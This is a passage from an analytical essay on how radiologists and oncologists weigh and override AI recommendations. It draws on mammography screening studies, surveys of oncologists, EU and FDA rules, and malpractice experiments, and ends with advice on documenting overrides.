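The German figures are the differences between triple and double reading. The Scottish group differs slightly from the other two because it includes some mammograms that a human reader had flagged but arbitration had dismissed. Four of the 11 Scottish cancers were in these mammograms, so the AI gave the readers a second chance to examine cases they had already dismissed.

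The German radiologists recalled about four times as large a share of the cases flagged only by the AI as the others did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the Stockholm and Scottish radiologists had been dismissing many detectable cancers, the more receptive German group should have found many more. This is only weak evidence, because the three programmes used different software and screened different age groups, and a few more or fewer cancers would change the figures in the last column.

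The Scottish study also recorded how long the extra looks took and why readers usually dismissed the AI's flags. Almost two thirds of the looks took 30 seconds or less. In 54% of the dismissed cases, the readers had compared the image with the woman's earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign. These are good reasons, and the first depends on information that an AI reading only the latest mammogram doesn't have. A quick look doesn't show whether a reader was careless or skilled. Three of the seven women recalled after a look of 30 seconds or less had cancer, so some of the missed cancers must have been fairly obvious once the AI had marked them.

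Finding a cancer also does not always benefit the woman. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI caught were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four triple-negative ones, which are more aggressive.

### Cancers that readers dismissed

The best evidence on dismissed flags comes from Britain. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI for mammograms of 50,000 women at two London centres. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it. Because the mammograms were old, the researchers knew what had happened to the women over the following 39 months, and the readers' decisions could not affect any patient.

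The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Routine screening had caught 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 were found between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round. An AI might have found the cancers in the last two groups years earlier.

An AI can correctly flag a woman as having cancer but mark the wrong area of her mammogram. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. A pair that found nothing in the marked area had judged it correctly, and recalling the woman might or might not have revealed the actual tumour. In the other 48 cases, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly, though in 20 of them it had also marked other areas. Some of the 93 women presumably had changes too faint to justify a recall at the time.

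The readers also dismissed cancers that humans had flagged. With two human readers, at least one had flagged 51 of the cancers that appeared between rounds or at the next one, and arbitration kept 21 of them. With the AI as second reader, the number flagged rose to 124, but arbitration kept only 31. The pairs therefore dismissed 59% of the flagged cancers when both readers were human and 75% when the second was the AI. They dismissed the AI's early warnings more often, but they weren't good at recognising early cancers regardless of who had flagged them.

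They had a reason to be strict. Arbitration in the AI arrangement spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, but it also dismissed 117 cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged, or one for about every 33 women spared. Overall, the arrangement with the AI found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women and the one with two humans found 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

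*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms and simulated replacing the second reader with it. In the simulation, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. The two studies differ in other ways besides the use of real arbitrators, but anyone buying an AI based on a simulation should check its assumptions about the people who will review the AI's flags.

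Arbitrators also have more to review. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, replacing the second reader with the AI halved the number of readings but raised arbitrations by 142%. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would still fall by 36% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### PRAIM and the warning after a normal reading

German radiologists in the PRAIM study were much more willing to act on the software's warnings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used a program called Vara MG. The program warns about a mammogram only after the radiologist has called it normal. It marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist then either changes the reading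 or rejects the warning.

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| The software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had called it normal, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Recalled after the consensus discussion | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings. About half of the accepted warnings led to a recall, and 38% of the women recalled had cancer.

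Accepting a warning in PRAIM only sent the mammogram to a consensus discussion with both original readers and a head radiologist, so a radiologist who was half persuaded risked little by accepting. The results therefore don't show that German radiologists trust software ten times as much as Swedish ones. Recalls, which followed 24% of the warnings, are a fairer comparison, but even that figure could overstate the software's influence, because the other radiologist may have flagged some of these women independently. The PRAIM software also gave its strongest rating to only 1.5% of mammograms, while the Stockholm AI flagged 5.7%, and rarer warnings are probably easier to take seriously. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading the mammograms rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds for those the software had not labelled either way.

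The radiologist first reads the mammogram without seeing any warning from the software, which may also limit the automation bias found in the mammography experiments. But this protection is incomplete, because the software also labels more than half of all mammograms "normal", and radiologists can see that label in their list of cases before they start reading.

Radiologists sometimes disagreed with the software's "normal" label as well. They sent 8,032 mammograms with that label to a consensus discussion, recalled 1,905 of the women, and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than 3 when they accepted the software's warnings. Accepting the "normal" label would have spared the 1,905 women a recall but missed the 20 cancers, so whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how one weighs the two.

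Nobody yet knows what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the warning. Eisemann and colleagues expect to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Their claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is too strong, because a second radiologist read every mammogram and might have caught some of them.

PRAIM estimates that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at about the same recall rate. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software. Some used Vara's viewer to read mammograms labelled normal, then switched to another viewer for the difficult ones, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the figures were 6.4 and 6.0. DCIS, an early form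 of breast cancer, accounted for more than half of the estimated increase, and some of the women diagnosed with it might never have become ill from it.

### MASAI and the cancers between screening rounds

Researchers usually judge whether extra detection helps by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. If an AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer of these. MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, was designed to measure this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result for nearly 106,000 women. For half of them, the AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the high-risk ones. It also marked suspicious areas. The other half had ordinary double reading.

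There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The statistical uncertainty ranges from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. Invasive interval cancers were somewhat fewer with AI (75 against 89), but the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

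Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers rather than from a drop in interval cancers. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers, so the extra detections alone would have raised it from about 74% to 78% (6.4 / 8.16) with no change in interval cancers. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused symptoms, sensitivity overstates the benefit.

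Even so, MASAI is the strongest evidence that a screening programme can use AI to cut radiologists' reading by 44% without worsening outcomes for the women it screens.

The MASAI trial provides almost no evidence about how radiologists handle disagreement with the AI. They had its help as they read, so we cannot count how often they changed their minds or refused to. A screening programme could get the same results whether its radiologists weighed each of the AI's marks carefully or followed most of them, and the difference would show only once the software began to make mistakes.

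### Letting the AI settle a dispute between two radiologists

In all these programmes, humans decide what to do about a disagreement. Letting the AI break a tie between two radiologists has had much less testing.

*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* examines whether an AI could tell cancers from false alarms in 2,257 mammograms of women whom radiologists had recalled after double reading and arbitration. At the chosen cutoff, the AI would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls, but sensitivity would have dropped from 96.7% to 91.1%, a difference of 17 of the 305 malignant lesions. Because the AI reviewed only women the radiologists had already decided to recall, it could not catch a cancer that arbitration had dismissed.

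In the Stockholm follow-up, 2,490 mammograms were flagged by exactly one of the two radiologists. The AI also flagged 632 of them.

| How the dispute is settled | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists discuss every case and can see the AI's result (what happened) | 507 | 70 |
| The AI decides | 632 | At least 61 |
| Radiologists discuss only cases that the AI also flagged | 244 | 61 |

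The AI would have recalled more women than the radiologists did and possibly found fewer cancers. It would have found at least 61. The radiologists dismissed 388 of the 632 cases in which the AI agreed with a flag, and if only nine of those women had cancer, the AI would have found as many cancers as the discussion did. That is quite possible, given that a quarter of the women recalled from the 632 had cancer.

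The last arrangement looks attractive for a programme short of radiologists. It would have avoided 1,858 discussions and 263 recalls, but it would also have missed nine cancers. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but the women being screened should probably have a say in it.

The AI correctly flagged 61 of the 70 known cancers, or 87%. That is well above the 50% a tie-breaker needs, but it's inflated because radiologists recalled disputed cases more often when the AI had flagged them, which gave them more chances to find cancer in those cases. Including the cases without cancer would not give a better figure. As far as anyone knows, about 97% of the disputed mammograms showed no cancer, so a machine that called them all normal would be right about 97% of the time and miss every cancer. The single accuracy figure in the earlier tie-break examples, *q*, works only if the two kinds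 of error matter about equally. For mammograms, a hospital needs separate figures for cancers caught and false alarms.

### What carries over to treatment

A tumour board could adopt the record-keeping almost unchanged. Its members would write down their own recommendations before seeing the machine's, then note each disagreement, what they decided and why. After a year, the hospital would know whether the board ever acts on a recommendation that none of its members had thought of. The Stockholm and London results suggest that it may not do so often, so a better machine might change few decisions.

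Accepting a machine's mistaken advice is less risky in screening than in treatment. A radiologist who accepts a false warning sends a woman for further imaging and causes her some anxious days, but the tests will usually settle the matter. An oncologist who accepts a bad treatment recommendation may have no such intermediate test. A board could sometimes add one, such as another biopsy or a heart scan before choosing the drug, but it can only correct the facts on which the treatment depends.

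Screening also eventually provides some evidence of whether the AI or the radiologists were right. If an AI flags a mammogram, radiologists dismiss the flag and a cancer appears in the same spot two years later, the AI was arguably right. This evidence is imperfect, because the tumour may have started growing after the mammogram, and some cancers would never have harmed the woman. But researchers can collect such cases and use them to improve the software, the radiologists' discussions or both.

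If the violin maker takes one drug, nobody will see what would have happened on two. Of every 22 patients like her who relapse on one drug, about four would have avoided relapse if they had also taken the second. If she relapses, nobody can tell whether she was one of those four. Even a careful record of her case can't show which recommendation was right, and neither can the records of patients who stay well. Finding out which recommendation works better on average requires comparing many similar patients, preferably assigned to the two treatments at random.

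## Who answers for the decision, and what the patient is told

Someone has to answer for the violin maker's treatment, even though nobody may ever know which recommendation was right. In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, 204 US oncologists considered a similar case, in which an approved AI model had selected a different treatment from the one they planned to recommend. The most common response, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide.

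The survey also asked who should understand these models and who should be responsible for them.

| View | Share of oncologists |
|---|---|
| Patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions | 81.4% |
| Patients should consent to the use of AI in diagnosis | 56.4% |
| Oncologists must be able to explain a treatment model | 84.8% |
| Patients must be able to explain it too | 23.0% |
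| Developers should be responsible for legal problems that AI causes | 90.7% |
| Physicians should share that responsibility | 47.1% |
| Hospitals should share it | 43.1% |
| Oncologists should protect patients from biased AI | 76.5% |
| Confident of judging how representative a model's data are | 27.9% |

About three quarters of the oncologists accepted a duty to protect patients from biased software, but just over a quarter thought they could check for that bias. A physician who can't tell whether the training data included people like her patient has little basis for deciding how much to trust the recommendation.

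Where the patient is treated may also matter. Compared with other oncologists, those at academic hospitals had about three times the odds of saying they would switch to the AI's recommendation, and about two and a half times the odds of saying they would leave the choice to the patient. The question was hypothetical, and just over half of the oncologists who received the survey completed it. The survey ran from November 2022 to July 2023, when ChatGPT was new and probably few oncologists had much experience asking a language model about a case.

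### Whether a choice helps the patient

Many oncologists would ask patients to choose between two recommendations without expecting them to understand the software behind one of them. Hantel and colleagues call this paradoxical, but it is less so than it looks. The violin maker doesn't need to know how a program works, any more than she needs to know how her oncologist's memory works. Once she knows how the second drug changes her risks of relapse and numbness, she can judge better than anyone which treatment suits her.

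Letting the patient choose works only if the two recommendations differ because of something she can judge. If the software recommended two drugs because it had read an outdated pathology report, she can't settle the dispute. Suppose the oncologist is right in 70% of such disputes and patients pick each side equally often. They will end up with the right treatment only 50% of the time, and some will blame themselves when it goes wrong.

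When the oncologist and the software recommend different treatments, the oncologist should find out why before presenting both to the patient. She should also say which treatment she prefers and why, because the patient came for advice and a neutral description of two options doesn't provide it. An oncologist who thinks one option is clearly harmful shouldn't offer it just because the software recommended it.

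### Consent to the software and news of a disagreement

A patient can sign a form consenting to the hospital's use of AI and never learn what it recommended, even if that recommendation conflicted with her physician's.

*Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care* reports a late 2024 survey of 330 cancer patients, in which 80.2% were comfortable with AI in screening and 70.4% with AI helping to make a diagnosis. But we can infer little from this about how much patients want to be told when AI disagrees with their doctor.

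In treatment, there is a strong case for telling patients that the AI disagrees with their oncologist if the disagreement remains after the oncologist's checks, since it may point to a real alternative. The decision is harder in screening. In the Stockholm trial, radiologists dismissed 1,800 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. Telling all these women would frighten many of them over harmless findings, and they could do little with the information except seek another scan. But if the screening programme said nothing, it would be withholding information that a few of them would badly want if cancer appeared later. The programme could at least explain in advance that radiologists sometimes overrule the software, and give women their results on request.

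### The right to override in European law

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight mainly by regulating how developers design the software. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

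This guarantees that a clinician can override a recommendation, but it doesn't specify when she should or who is liable if she is wrong. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. It doesn't require a second person to confirm a program's chemotherapy recommendation before an oncologist acts on it.

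Most software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions will count as high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The law firm explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale, as the vast majority do. A general chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it for medical use may fall outside the category, even if oncologists use it every day.

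None of these duties applies yet. They will apply to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. That is a year later than originally planned. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the amendments setting these dates came into force on 27 July 2026.

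The rules could change again before 2028, because the EU is also revising its law on medical devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws but keep rules on human oversight for hospitals that use high-risk devices. The European Commission has proposed letting developers certify some software themselves, but programs for serious or critical conditions would stay in the higher risk classes, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*. Those programs presumably include most cancer software.

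### What US regulators ask of the software

US law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device unless it passes four tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in guidance from January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet all of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
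2. It works from medical information such as patient records, test reports, guidelines and published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Programs that read mammograms or plan radiotherapy from a CT scan fail the first test. A program that lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a confirmed diagnosis can pass all four. Software that matches the result of an authorised genetic test for lung cancer to approved drugs may be exempt if a clinician types in the result, but software that reads the patient's file of genetic variants is a device.

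A program that returns one specific treatment normally fails the third test, although the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. When oncologists reasonably disagree, at least two options are appropriate, so a program that names one treatment would be a device, while one that ranks both could be exempt. But the treatment at the top of a ranked list may sway a tumour board just as much as a single answer.

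To meet the fourth test, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how it works, whom its data came from and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also show what patient information it has and what is missing. In one of the guidance's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs passes if it identifies the studies behind the ranking, provides their full reports, notes the strength of each and shows which ones best match the patient. In another, a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on 100,000 past cases, fails because it discloses too little about its inputs and data and doesn't show which variables led to its suggestions.

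A language model could cite studies for an oncologist to read, but it would have more trouble showing how those studies led to its recommendation for a particular patient, since its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The FDA's guidance also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because the clinician would have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't settle which decisions count as urgent.

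Letting clinicians review the basis of a recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that they weigh it well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew how accurate the AI was, but its predictions didn't help them on average. The FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 conference paper published by an aeronautics institute. The later experiments with mammograms are much more relevant and suggest that the concern is justified.

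### Four ways a lawsuit could begin

Whether software counts as a medical device doesn't determine who is liable when a patient is harmed. In a typical US malpractice case, the patient has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful physician would have done, and that this caused the injury. That standard still applies when the physician consults an AI, but either side may use the AI's recommendation as evidence.

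| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The physician followed it** | Little ground for a claim, though a known side effect may still lead to one | The patient may sue, and the physician has to show that a careful colleague could have accepted the advice |
| **The physician rejected it** | The patient may sue, and can point to the correct advice that the physician turned down | The physician spared the patient an error, so the override gives no ground for a claim |

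A physician risks liability if she follows a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one, but neither mistake is automatically negligent. The court should ask whether her decision was reasonable at the time, when nobody knew whether the machine was right. If she chose an accepted treatment, she has a good defence even if the machine's choice would have worked better. Departing from accepted treatment on the machine's advice is riskier, because the advice doesn't show that a careful physician would have agreed. The details of the law differ between states and countries, and courts have had few AI cases in which to settle them.

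The cause of harm can also be much easier to prove after one decision than after the other. Suppose the violin maker takes one drug, relapses and sues because the oncologist rejected the software's advice to add the second. Only about 4 of every 22 such relapses, or 18%, would have been avoided with both drugs. Courts usually require proof that the decision more likely than not caused the harm, so she would probably lose, though some US states allow claims for a lost chance of a better outcome. If she takes both drugs and loses the feeling in her fingers, the cause is fairly obvious. The oncologist's best protection would be having discussed that risk with her beforehand, given her work.

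The law may therefore give the oncologist a reason to resist the machine's more aggressive advice for a treatment like this one. The legal position is very different for a radiologist who dismisses a warning about a visible tumour.

### What mock jurors made of a missed finding

An experiment reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) tested how ordinary people judge that radiologist. More than 1,300 participants considered hypothetical lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

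| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI had missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI had missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged it much more harshly if an AI had caught it. An AI that also missed the bleed did little by itself to protect the radiologist, and the difference between 56% and 50% could be chance. Participants were more lenient when they were told about the AI's error rates. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to see AI as magic until they are told it makes mistakes. Or participants who learned how rarely the AI misses a bleed may have concluded that this one must have been very hard to see.

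A real jury hears expert witnesses and has to reach a verdict together, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The participants also judged missed findings on scans, not choices between treatments. But the gap between 50% and nearly 75% is large, and a radiologist who hears about it has a reason to act on the machine's warnings, even doubtful ones. An unnecessary scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. In screening, this could increase recalls even if the software doesn't improve.

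The same radiologist might prefer not to have the AI. Whether that would protect her depends on how she would use the AI. Suppose she misses 10 bleeds without it, and every one leads to a trial. If she loses 56% of trials, she would lose 5.6 of these on average. Now suppose an AI flags 7 of the 10 bleeds.

| Warnings she acts on | Bleeds still missed | Cases lost on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 10 | 6.75 |
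| 1 of 7 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 2 of 7 | 8 | 5.25 |
| 4 of 7 | 6 | 3.75 |

She is worse off with the AI only if she ignores nearly all of its warnings. If she acts on even two of the seven, catching those bleeds more than makes up for the harsher verdicts on the others. Fear of creating evidence against herself is therefore a poor reason to avoid a good system, though it could still influence physicians who haven't worked this out. That fear may matter more for an oncologist who can choose case by case whether to consult a language model. She might avoid consulting it when she doubts her own plan, because the record would show that the model disagreed with her. A hospital can remove that temptation by running the software on every case.

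A follow-up experiment suggests that jurors also care about how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case, again involving a missed brain bleed. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions of the case, but nearly 75% of participants found that he had failed in his duty of care when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice.

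Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the experiment didn't explore the reasons. A second look may make the radiologist seem more careful. One of the researchers, the law professor Brian Sheppard, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results can help hospitals decide which AI to buy and which workflow to require. Hospitals should be wary of choosing a workflow only because it impresses jurors, since the extra look may not find any more bleeds. But if the first look comes before the AI's answer, it preserves the radiologist's unassisted judgement, which is worth having regardless of what jurors think.

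### What the oncology societies advise

The two largest oncology societies want humans to stay accountable. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published six principles for AI in 2024. Under these principles, patients and clinicians should know when AI is used in care, and institutions should have policies that protect both groups' freedom to make decisions. In its 2025 guidance on language models, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) asks for formal validation of the tools clinicians use, openness about their limits, and explicit human accountability for clinical decisions.

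This seems to conflict with the Dana-Farber survey, in which fewer than half of the oncologists thought physicians should share responsibility for legal problems arising from AI. Dana-Farber's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications* quotes Andrew Hantel asking whether AI will one day be a licensed practitioner in its own right, and which humans would then be responsible for its recommendations. AI is not licensed now, so the licensed practitioner is still the oncologist who signs the prescription.

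Neither society advises oncologists on what to do when they disagree with the software's recommendation. Both make clear that the decision is the oncologist's, which is useful mainly to hospitals that might otherwise treat the recommendation as the default.

### When the patient brings the machine's opinion

Patients can now get an opinion from a chatbot without a referral, a fee or a wait. The FDA treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device, but in its 2026 guidance it says little about such software except that existing policies apply. The law firm Covington lists patient software among the guidance's main omissions.

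An oncologist whose patient brings in a chatbot's opinion should first ask to see exactly what the patient typed. The violin maker might have described her work and her fear of losing it, but not mentioned that the cancer had reached her lymph nodes. The hospital's software has the lymph node finding but nothing about her work or her fear, so the two programs may disagree simply because they were given different information.

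A chatbot's answer can also depend on how the patient words the question. Someone who asks "Do I really need chemotherapy?" may get a more sceptical answer than someone who asks for the best way to avoid a relapse. ESMO's guidance says that chatbots for patients should add to clinical care and not replace it, which seems right but won't help an oncologist much during a consultation. She can more usefully treat the printout as a clue to what the patient is worried about, and look up any claim she can check, such as one about a trial she hasn't read. If the printout matches her own recommendation, she shouldn't present that as independent confirmation, since the patient may have typed her recommendation into the chatbot.

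### What to write down

An oncologist who overrides a recommendation should leave enough of a record for another physician to understand why. At a minimum, it needs:

- what the software recommended, with its version and the date, since the same program may answer differently after an update
- what the oncologist had planned before seeing the recommendation
- any important fact that the software lacked or got wrong
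- the reason for the override, including any evidence or colleague consulted
- what the patient heard about the options and what she chose

For the violin maker, this could take four sentences. The software recommended two drugs but had no information about the patient's occupation. The oncologist had planned one drug and kept to that plan because numb fingers could end the patient's career. The oncologist explained that adding the second drug would lower the risk of relapse from 22 to 18 in 100 but leave 15 in 100 patients with lasting numbness. The patient chose one drug.

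The oncologist should record the reason for overriding the AI's recommendation before anyone knows how the treatment turns out, because a reason that first appears after a relapse looks like an excuse. "Clinical judgement" is too vague to be worth recording, since it would fit any override, good or bad.

Hospitals should ask physicians for a short reason when they accept a recommendation as well as when they override it. If only overrides require paperwork, a tired physician has one more motive to agree with the machine, and the hospital will have no record of why she did.
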